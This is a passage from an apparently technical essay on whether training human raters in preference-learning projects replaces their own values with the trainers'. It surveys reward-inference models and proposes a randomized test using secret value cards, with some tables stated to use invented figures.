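The second group shows how much of the agreement is politeness. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a trainer points out a conflict, 60% of the first group revise their labels towards partial return and 45% of the second group revise theirs towards regret. Much of the change would then probably come from willingness to go along with the trainer. The agreement ratings from the delivery game can't show this, because every rater who gave one had already taken the course and nobody invited them to revise.

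Developers also need to decide whether they are asking raters to accept a format for answers or a rule about what to value. A rater may be happy to report which segment has the higher score so far without thinking that segment is better. That is enough if the rule is only a format and the learner treats it as one. A rater's endorsement is weaker support for a rule about what to value than for a reporting format, because someone with no settled view may sincerely endorse whatever reasons the trainer gives first.

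### Using a model that fits untrained raters

If raters understand the rule and reject it, the developer can look for a model of what they do instead. The regret model is the obvious candidate, since it predicted untrained labels better than partial return did. Knox and colleagues list three assumptions behind it:

- Raters choose with logistic noise around a score.
- They can recognise the best available behaviour when they see it.
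- They judge decisions rather than luck.

The assumption that raters can recognise the best behaviour is most doubtful when they have little expertise in the task. Knox and colleagues partly tested this with a game in which the best route was hard to find, and the regret model still fitted better.

The better fit also helped the learner, but mainly when labels were scarce. Knox and colleagues split their 1,812 labels into smaller sets and trained an agent on each. With roughly 18 to 90 labels per set, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did, but both models always did so with about 180 or more. A developer with plenty of labels may therefore gain little from the better-fitting model.

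That comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the data included extra pairs that the researchers had collected to help it. Without those pairs, the agent trained under partial return drove worse than one that moved at random. Developers who keep partial return should therefore plan to collect the extra pairs it needs.

#### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model can go wrong when raters have uncorrected misunderstandings about the world. Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses a point per move. In one segment, the robot moves one square to the left edge of the map. In another, it makes ordinary progress over two moves. A rater who thinks robots leaving on the left reappear on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer the first segment. If the rater is wrong about the map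 and the learner assumes the preference reflects regret, the learner will conclude that the rater finds something valuable at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a score they call the bootstrapped return:

r₁ + … + rₙ + V(xₙ)

This model resembles the change in expected return without the starting value, except that V is now the return the rater believes will follow, whether or not the rater is right. The learner estimates both V and the rewards from the labels. It can distinguish them because rewards count at every step and V counts only where the segment ends. The rater's false belief about the left edge then affects the estimate of V but not the estimate of what the rater wants.

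The next table shows when a learner with unlimited labels will recover the right goals, according to their analysis. For raters who judge by regret, the analysis assumes that the learner knows how the world works.

| How raters judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
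| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row. It handles raters who use partial return because partial return is a special case of the model in which V is zero everywhere.

A small example shows how partial return fails. Suppose a rater values one action at 0 and another at 0.5. One segment contains the worse action but ends in a state from which the rater expects to gain 1 more point. The other contains the better action but ends in a state from which the rater expects to lose 1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the segment with the worse action 82% of the time. If most of the data consists of pairs like this, a learner that assumes partial return will conclude that the worse action is better, even though the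 labels are honest and the rater's beliefs may be correct.

The guarantee depends on two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the rater's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the rater prefers a segment exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that they imagine the segment's influence fading in the long run. The model also assumes that raters see everything relevant in the segment and have one fixed picture of how the world works.

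The evidence comes only from simulated raters. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50 labels per person, that would take 300 people for a map of 25 squares. Learning was even slower when the raters' expectations about the future mattered more relative to the rewards.

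Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave bootstrapped return to future work in the 2026 version of their study, and other researchers are still proposing new scores, such as the one in *SP3O*. A developer who adopts bootstrapped return would therefore need to check that it fits real raters.

Bootstrapped return also can't undo the substitution of a trainer's values for the rater's own. It separates a rater's goals from their beliefs about what will happen, but if a trainer has taught the rater that coins are worth +1, the learner will infer that this value is one of the rater's goals.

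### Choosing comparisons on which the rules agree

Developers can sometimes avoid the choice between rules by changing which segments raters compare. If two segments start and end in the same place, the rater's expectations about the future are the same for both, so they cancel out. Marklund and Van Roy found that pairs with a shared ending made learning faster, and Knox and colleagues had noticed the same cancellation earlier. When nothing depends on chance, two such segments differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in partial return.

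Suppose that coins stay in place, as in the original delivery game, and that two routes join the same pair of squares. The longer one takes 4 moves and passes 3 coins, and the shorter one takes 2 moves and passes none. If a coin is worth *w*, the longer route leads by

(−4 + 3*w*) − (−2) = 3*w* − 2

A rater who values coins at +1 picks the longer route 73% of the time, and one who values them at −1 picks it less than 1% of the time. These figures are the same whether the rater follows partial return or regret, so the learner can tell the two raters apart without training either of them to follow a particular rule.

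This is an easy remedy for disagreements about the rule, but it has limits. Pairs with a shared ending don't directly show how raters judge unfinished behaviour. Such pairs are easy to find on a map, but conversations seldom end in exactly the same state. When results depend on chance, a good decision and a bad one can also lead to the same place, and regret would then distinguish the two segments where partial return might not.

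### Learning the reporting rule from data

A developer who doesn't know what rule people follow could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, studied this for people's actions rather than their comparisons. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

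Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot learn the rule without assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or the person plans fairly close to optimally.

They tested this on 12 simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, and others were shortsighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Half of them also acted with random noise. A neural network learned to imitate each person's planning, and the program then searched for rewards under which the network would act as the person did. The table shows the reward an agent earned by pursuing the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

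| What the learner assumes | Average over 12 people | Perfect planner | Noisy but unbiased planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Noisy planning | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Known goals in some tasks; it learns the planning | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Nearly optimal planning; it adjusts from there | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Nothing about how well people plan | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
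| Perfect planning, with exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner's decision rule was safer than assuming the wrong one. An exact model of perfect planning recovered almost everything from a perfect planner but almost nothing from a planner with some noise. The learned models never matched the exact model's result with the perfect planner, because the network only approximated planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers need a compromise between flexible methods and known facts about human bias.

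A learner can predict people well while being wrong about what they want, even when no one has trained them to fit its model. The learner that assumed nothing about how well people plan predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves on new maps, the best result of any method, but the values it inferred were almost worthless. The exact model recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

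Rater training usually tries to teach people a rule in a game with assigned values. A developer could instead use the same game to measure the rule people already follow. Because the values in the game are known, the developer can infer the rule from the labels, and could then use it to interpret the same people's labels on a task where the values are unknown. This would satisfy the assumption of known goals without teaching raters how to answer.

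The plan depends on people following the same rule in both places. The study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues slightly supports this, because its untrained groups agreed with the regret model about equally often in the delivery game and the spaceship game. But the two games were almost the same, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases for different kinds of task. Someone who judges delivery routes by regret may judge medical advice differently. Shah and colleagues also used 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment, which suggests the method needs a lot of data. Larger datasets and networks won't remove the need for assumptions, as Xing's 2026 result for comparisons shows.

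### How much a wrong model costs

No remedy will remove the mismatch completely, so a developer needs to know how much the remaining error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this for learning from actions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their pessimistic result is that, for any assumed model and any dataset of continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the values inferred from their actions could still be badly wrong. They construct this person by making the behaviour depart from the model only at the actions in the dataset.

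They consider such a person unlikely in practice, and they are surely right about ordinary behaviour. Rater training may be an exception. If a course uses practice pairs that closely resemble the ones raters will later label, it changes their answers exactly where the developer collects data. Nobody has tested this inference from the construction on raters, but it is a reason to draw practice pairs from a different task.

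Their optimistic result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*

*D* is the average gap between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with their values. *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. A better model that halves *D* also halves the limit on the squared error. The result assumes that once an option starts to become less attractive as some value rises, it won't become more attractive as that value rises further. Most ordinary biases seem to satisfy this, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that doesn't.

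Their experiments fit the optimistic result. In small grids where the robot slipped 30% of the time, they simulated people who underestimated the slipping or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. They also recorded 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people and gave the learner models that increasingly resembled that program. The inferred values improved steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the values.

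This is encouraging for developers who improve the learner's model, but it gives little reassurance about substitution. If raters only repeat what the trainers value, their labels don't depend on their own values, and the condition that the limit relies on fails. A close fit to the labels also doesn't show that *D* is small, because *D* compares real behaviour with the model's prediction for the rater's true values, which nobody knows.

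#### Errors that cost more than others

Some wrong models do more harm than others. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that treating a person with a systematic bias as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original guess about their values. But a bias can help if the learner's model includes it. In one example, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are, so their behaviour gives no evidence about those rewards. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals which one they prefer.

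This is an argument against training raters out of every departure from a rule. If the developer understands how raters depart from it, the departures may be informative, and training that removes them may remove that information too.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), by Milli and Dragan, compares two ways a person and a robot can misread each other. A literal person pursues their goal, while a pedagogic person acts to teach the goal to a robot that takes behaviour at face value. The robot can either take behaviour at face value or interpret it as teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot always does worse when it interprets a literal person's behaviour as teaching than when it takes a pedagogic person's behaviour at face value.

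If the person is literal, a literal robot has the correct model of them, so a robot that looks for lessons in their behavior can't do better. If the robot is literal, a person who adapts to it by teaching does at least as well as a literal person. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot that looks for lessons from a literal person.

For rater training, the corresponding mistake is to build a learner that assumes raters have absorbed their training when they haven't. It seems safer to keep the learner's rule simple, tell raters how it will interpret their labels and let them adapt. This would also help people who exaggerate to teach the system, as players of the ultimatum game may have done, because they would no longer have to guess how the learner works. The comparison is loose, however, because the proof assumes that the person and the robot have the same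 goal and that the person is teaching their own goal, so it doesn't cover raters who are passing on someone else's.

### Collecting labels under several rules

Developers don't have to choose only one rule. They could collect several datasets, each under a different preference model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. The lottery shows what a learner could gain by combining the datasets.

Suppose a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning costs $2, and each dollar spent is worth 1 point to the rater. Without noise, labels about outcomes show that the rater prefers winning to losing, but not by how much. Labels about decisions put limits on the size of that preference. If the rater says buying the ticket is a bad decision, the prize must be worth less than 2,000 points to them. If they say the same ticket would be a good decision at 50 cents, the prize must be worth more than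 500.

The learner can combine the datasets by searching for one reward function that makes both sets of labels probable:

total loss = loss under partial return on the outcome labels + loss under regret on the decision labels

This could also fix the weakness of partial return in tasks that end at a goal. A few decision labels in which raters prefer driving towards the destination would rule out any reward function under which the van does best by never arriving. The developer could then collect most labels under the simple rule and only a few under the harder one.

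If the two datasets imply different values, the developer also learns that either the raters didn't follow one of the rules or one of the courses changed what they reported about their values. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two courses that teach the same coin value will produce matching estimates whatever the raters think of coins.

The proposal requires raters who can follow each rule on request, and so far raters have done this reliably only for partial return. Raters who learn two rules may also mix them up, so it would be safer to assign each rule to a separate random group. That would require more people, and combining their answers would require assuming that the groups hold similar values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest the idea for future research but haven't tested it.

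### Which remedy suits which case

The table assumes that the labels should represent the raters' own values or their community's, except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Favoured remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are wrong about how the task works | Correct the facts | Raters want to get the facts right, and a correction needn't mention what is good |
| Raters hold false beliefs that trainers can't find or correct | A model that separates goals from beliefs | The learner doesn't need correct beliefs, but it needs many more labels |
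| Raters misjudge the agent | Show everyone the same recent behaviour | The best belief to teach is uncertain, so evidence is safer than a forecast |
| Raters misread the question | Reword it and test the new wording | The developer decides what the question means, but wording can have unintended effects |
| Raters miscalculate | Practice marked against each rater's own point values | The rater's own aims determine the correct answer |
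| Raters accept the rule as a way of reporting | Train them, using practice pairs from another task | The rule changes what the label records without requiring a change in values |
| Raters understand the rule and reject it | A model that fits them, or pairs with the same start and end | The labels already express a considered judgment |
| Nobody knows what rule raters follow | Measure it in games with known values | A learned rule is safer than a wrong guess if raters use the same rule elsewhere |
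| One rule leaves important values undetermined | Separate datasets under different rules | Labels about outcomes and decisions contain different information |
| Raters disagree with the trainers about what is good | Keep the disagreement in the data | Training would replace the values that the labels should measure |
| Raters disagree, but their job is to apply the developer's policy | Train them in the policy | The labels should express the developer's judgment |

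## Testing whether training has replaced the raters' values

A developer who trains raters needs to find out whether the training has replaced their values. A labelling project's usual checks can't show this, because replacing the raters' values can improve the results of every check. A better test compares trained raters with untrained ones, and starts with values that the trainers don't know.

### Why the usual checks fail

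Developers often judge a reward function by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the rater's choice higher. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how informative this measure is, using about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Wu reversed some of the labels at random, trained reward functions on the altered data and tested them on unaltered labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed which reply the reward function favoured in 11% of the test pairs.

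If training replaced the raters' values, this would be harder to notice than Wu's random label reversals, which reduced accuracy to chance once they reached 50%. A training course shifts labels in one direction, and the developer would normally test the reward function on more labels from the same trained raters, so accuracy will rise if they have all learned the same lesson.

Agreement between raters has a similar weakness. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that agreement is evidence that a measurement can be repeated (reliability), but not that it captures what it is supposed to capture (validity). According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) adds that a team can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception. Teaching every rater the same lesson can easily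 produce this kind of agreement.

Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. Several knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data. Eight checked whether a sample of the labels seemed right. That check would easily miss substitution, because labels that express the staff's values will look right to the staff.

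Few researchers check whether raters give the same answers later. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported doing so. Even this check can miss that training has replaced a rater's values, because a rater who has learned that coins are good can keep saying so for months.

### A test with an answer key

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave all their subjects the same values, so their results can't show whether a subject was copying the trainers. A developer can test for this by assigning different values to different people and not telling the trainers who was assigned which values.

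Before the course, a computer randomly assigns each rater a private scoring card. On half of the cards a coin is worth +1, and on the other half it is worth −1. One group then takes the course exactly as the developer plans to run it, from trainers who don't know who holds which card. A control group receives cards but doesn't take the course. Everyone labels the same pairs, and the learner estimates a reward function from each person's labels. If the course teaches only a reporting rule, the learner should recover the trained raters' cards about as well as the control group's.

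The cards stay secret because trainers who knew them could adjust their lessons to fit, which they couldn't do with real raters. The control group shows how many mistakes come from people forgetting or misreading their cards. The cards can also vary several values independently, including one the course never mentions, to test whether any damage spreads beyond the course's topics.

#### A worked example

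Suppose raters compare two routes of equal length between the same two squares, and only one route passes coins. Partial return and regret agree on pairs like this, so any disagreement comes from the value of coins. The researchers' reward function values coins at +1. All the figures in this table are invented or follow from invented ones.

| | No substitution | Faulty training | Complete substitution |
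|---|---|---|---|
| Raters assigned a liking for coins pick the coin route | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Raters assigned a dislike pick the coin route | 10% | 70% | 95% |
| Labels agree with the researchers' reward function | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Two different raters agree | 50% | 68% | 90.5% |
| The same rater gives the same label twice | 82% | 70% | 90.5% |
| Average loss of the best single reward function | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
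| Labels agree with the rater's own card | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Information in a label about the rater's card | 0.53 bits | 0.05 bits | 0 bits |

After the faulty training, the labels fit a single reward function better, and the raters agree more with the researchers and with one another. Consistency over time falls because the raters who hold a dislike now waver. If they fully adopt what they were taught, however, consistency ends up higher than before the training. Repeating items can therefore detect the training's effect when it is partial but miss it when it is complete.

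The last row gives the mutual information between the label and the card, which is the amount that knowing one of them reduces our uncertainty about the other. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If raters pick the coin route with probability *p*, the uncertainty about a label is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. To get the mutual information, we take the uncertainty about a label from an unknown rater and subtract the average uncertainty that remains once we know the rater's card:

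- No substitution: H(0.5) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.1)] = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits
- Faulty training: H(0.8) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.7)] = 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits

So each label has lost about nine-tenths of its information about the rater's values, while agreement with the researchers has risen by 30 points.

These labels still carry some evidence about the rater's values. Over 50 of them, a rater who likes coins would pick the coin route about 45 times and one who dislikes coins about 35 times, so someone who knew these rates could usually tell the two apart. An ordinary learner doesn't have the rates. If a rater who dislikes coins picks the coin route 70% of the time, the learner scores that route higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and so wrongly represents the rater as liking coins.

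The cards also let the developer estimate λ, the weight that raters put on the trainers' values, which the labels alone could not reveal. A liking for coins gives the coin route a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, and a dislike that survives intact gives it −2.20. The trained raters with a dislike gave it 0.85, so

2.20λ − 2.20(1 − λ) = 0.85

and λ is about 0.69. The course has replaced roughly 70% of the value on the card.

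An effect this large would be obvious in a small test. Groups of 40 would bring the standard error below 3 points, given the spread between people assumed earlier for the delivery game. A developer worried about small amounts of substitution needs more people, not just more labels from each person.

### Pairs that separate the rule from the values

Raters who ignored the course would pass the secret-assignment test, because their values would not have changed. The developer therefore also needs pairs that show whether the raters learned the rule. The table shows what to expect from a rater whose card assigns coins a value of −1 and who took a course in partial return from trainers who value coins at +1.

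| What the rater does | No coins; one route heads for the destination, the other away from it | Same length, start and end; one route passes coins |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the course and judges by regret | Usually picks the route towards the destination | Usually avoids the coins |
| Applies partial return to their own card | Picks each route half the time | Usually avoids the coins |
| Applies partial return to the trainers' values | Picks each route half the time | Usually picks the coins |

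The pairs without coins test whether the rater follows the rule, while the pairs with matched routes test whose values the rater uses when applying it. A course works as its defenders claim only if raters' answers change on the pairs without coins and stay the same on the pairs with matched routes.

Some of the pairs should be close calls. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference in 40% of test pairs. Reversing the labels on the 30% with the largest difference changed its preference in only 23%. Raters probably also rely most on what a trainer has told them when the call is close, though nobody has tested this.

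### Values that people bring with them

A course that passes with cards may still fail with raters' own values. A card is clear and easy to remember, so raters may hold on to it better than to a half-formed opinion about how a chatbot should deliver bad news. But they may also give it up more easily, because they have no stake in it.

Nobody can check the labels directly against the raters' real values, so the developer must compare them with another measure. Psychologists look for convergent validity, which means that independent ways of measuring the same thing give similar results. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines validity as agreement between measures of the same thing that use methods as different as possible, and reliability as agreement when the methods are as similar as possible. It also requires discriminant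 validity, which means that measures of different things should not agree too closely.

Their method is to measure several traits in several ways and compare all the correlations. They reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test of both. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the test. The ratings apparently depended more on a general impression of each classmate than on courtesy.

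To apply this to raters, a developer could estimate how much each person values frank replies and short replies, once from comparisons and once from ratings of single replies. These correlations are invented:

| Correlation across raters | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Frankness in comparisons, frankness in ratings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Brevity in comparisons, brevity in ratings | 0.55 | 0.20 |
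| Frankness in comparisons, brevity in ratings | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Frankness in comparisons, brevity in comparisons | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In the control group, the two measures of each value correlate much more strongly with each other than with anything else. In the trained group, the strongest correlation is between two different values measured the same way. This could happen if the course favoured replies that were both frank and short, and some raters absorbed more of it than others. Their comparisons would then measure how far they had complied with it. The control group is needed because comparisons and ratings may disagree for reasons unrelated to training.

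The method has two weaknesses. A course may influence the ratings as well as the comparisons, in which case the two will agree because both reflect the trainers' values. A more independent measure would be what raters do when they use the chatbot themselves, such as which replies they keep. The correlations also don't detect a shift that all raters share. As with the panel that half absorbed its lesson, the estimates can rank people correctly while the average moves towards the trainers' value, so the developer must also compare the groups' averages.

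### Whether the question still means the same thing

Training can also change how raters interpret a question. Measurement invariance is the requirement that people with the same view give the same answers, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer. Health researchers test for it when patients fill in the same questionnaire before and after treatment. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* sets out three steps, which the table applies to raters who score replies on several aspects of helpfulness.

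| What must stay the same | What a failure could mean for raters |
|---|---|
| Which questions belong to which concept | "Helpful" has come to include political neutrality |
| How much each question counts towards the concept | Accuracy now matters more to "helpful", and warmth less |
| What level of opinion leads to each answer | Raters now need a bigger difference before they say "slightly better" |

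*Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) applied such tests to trials of therapy for insomnia, for depression in people with diabetes, and for loss of meaning after cancer. In all three datasets, there were signs that the meaning of answers had changed in the treated groups. There were also some signs of change in the control groups, though to a lesser extent or in the opposite direction, so the passage of time or repeated questioning may account for part of the change. Allowing for these changes made little difference to the trials' results. A developer whose labels fail an invariance test should therefore check how large the effect is before concluding that the labels are useless.

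These tests need many raters and several scaled questions for each concept, so comparisons alone are not enough. The tests can also pass when training has replaced the raters' values, for example if a course makes everyone care more about neutrality without changing how they understand the questions. A developer also can't check a rater's private standard against a better one because, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* puts it, the respondent is their own standard.

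### Reasons, endorsement and a later retest

People will often defend a choice they didn't make, so asking raters whether they stand by their labels is an unreliable check, though it seems the most direct one. Wu had 50 people compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies each and explain some of their choices on the following page. On four pairs, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. They didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases. One person picked a reply that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus, and then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

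People who didn't object to the swap may still have noticed it. The page did not show the two replies together, and nine of these people described the swap when asked about it in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, so written reasons may contain evidence that a simple "yes, I stand by that" does not.

A developer can test how much raters' endorsement of their labels means by mixing in some reversed labels. If raters endorse 93% of their real labels (an invented figure) and 91% of the reversed ones, their endorsement means almost nothing. The test involves deception, so it needs ethical approval and an explanation afterwards, which Wu gave. It should also come last, because Wu cites experiments in which people's later preferences moved towards choices researchers had falsely attributed to them.

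Raters' reasons are most useful when the developer collects them from both groups and gives them to a reader who doesn't know who took the course. If trained raters often cite a consideration that untrained raters hardly mention, the course probably supplied it. That influence could be legitimate, for instance if the course pointed out a factual error that untrained raters had missed.

Retesting raters some weeks later, when nobody is marking their answers, can show whether the effect lasts. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how long to wait. The control group needs a retest too, because people's understanding of a task changes as they do more of it. If the trained raters' answers went back to matching the control group's, that would suggest the course had changed only what they reported.

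Both groups should have a "can't tell" option, and the developer should count how often they use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded these answers, which is reasonable in a study of reporting rules but would hide some cases where training has replaced the raters' values. Suppose 100 untrained raters give 40 votes to reply A, 20 to B and 40 to "can't tell", while 100 trained raters give 70, 25 and 5. If the "can't tell" answers are excluded, support for A rises only from 67% to 74%. The larger change is that 35 more raters express a preference, which they may have got from the training.

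### Keeping the test from changing the raters

All these questions could affect the people who answer them. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) gives 14 recommendations for medical trials with this problem, and several apply directly to raters.

A test of whether training has replaced raters' values should measure every group in the same way, using the same neutrally worded questions. In the delivery-game training experiment, the trained and control groups answered different questions. The measurement also should not resemble the treatment. If a walking programme consists of people watching their pedometers, pedometers can't fairly measure its effect, because the control group then receives part of the programme. Similarly, control raters should not do marked practice as part of the test.

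Asking raters about their values before the course is a particular risk, because people who have just stated an opinion may defend it more firmly. French and colleagues describe the Solomon four-group design, which can detect this effect. It randomly assigns people to treatment or no treatment, and also to an opening questionnaire or none. If, again with invented figures, a course moved labels towards the trainers' values by 25 points among people without the questionnaire but by 10 points among those with it, a test that gave everyone the questionnaire would make the course look safer than it is. From the four-group comparison, the developer would also learn that the questionnaire protects raters, and could add it to the real course.

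French and colleagues would reserve this design for trials with several warning signs, because the effects of measurement are often small. Rater training has many of the signs they list, including subjective answers, repeated measurement and a short delay before the outcome. They also accept that researchers may sometimes hide what they are measuring, if the researchers withhold as little as possible for as short a time as possible and justify it to an ethics committee.

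### The protocol in order

1. Before collecting any labels, choose the pairs and the analysis, and decide how much lost information would rule the course out.
2. Run the secret-assignment test. If the learner can't recover the control group's cards, fix the instructions or the pairs and start again.
3. If it recovers the control group's cards but not the trained group's, change the course, for example by marking practice answers against each rater's own card. Then repeat the test with new people.
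4. Recruit new raters to answer from their own values. Randomly assign half of them to the course, and half of each group to an opening questionnaire about what they value.
5. Have everyone compare the same pairs under the same neutral question, with "can't tell" available, and then rate some of the options singly.
6. Repeat some of the pairs weeks later, with different staff and no pay at stake.
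7. Ask for reasons, and then for endorsement.

The buyer of a finished dataset can't assign its raters to groups, but can ask the seller for these results or hire untrained people from the same population to label a sample of the pairs. This second option gives weaker evidence than a randomised test, because a difference between the two sets of labels might come from the training course or from differences between the two groups of people.

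### What each result would justify

| Result | What the developer may conclude | What could remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| The learner recovers the cards equally well with and without the course | The course can teach its rule without replacing clear, assigned values on this kind of task | Effects on vague or personal values |
| The learner recovers the cards less well after the course | The labels are poor evidence about values that the course touches | Whether raters adopted the trainers' values or only complied |
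| Neither group's answers differ on the pairs that test the rule | The course didn't teach the rule, so the test says little about substitution | What a more effective course would do |
| For people's own values, both measures agree as well as in the control group, and the averages match | Substantial substitution on the tested topics is unlikely | An influence on topics outside the test, or opposite changes that cancel out in the averages |
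| The averages differ between trained and control groups | The course changed the answers | Whether it replaced values or corrected mistakes |
| Trained raters return to the control group's answers after a delay | The course mainly changed what they reported | Which answers they would defend after careful thought |
| Raters endorse their real labels far more often than reversed ones | They recognise the labels as their own | Whether they held those views before the course |

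The protocol compares trained raters only with untrained ones, so it will miss anything that influences both groups. If the wording of the question favours the company's view, or the company recruited only people who share it, the two groups will give similar answers and the course will look harmless. That may well be true, but the labels would still be a poor guide to what other people value.
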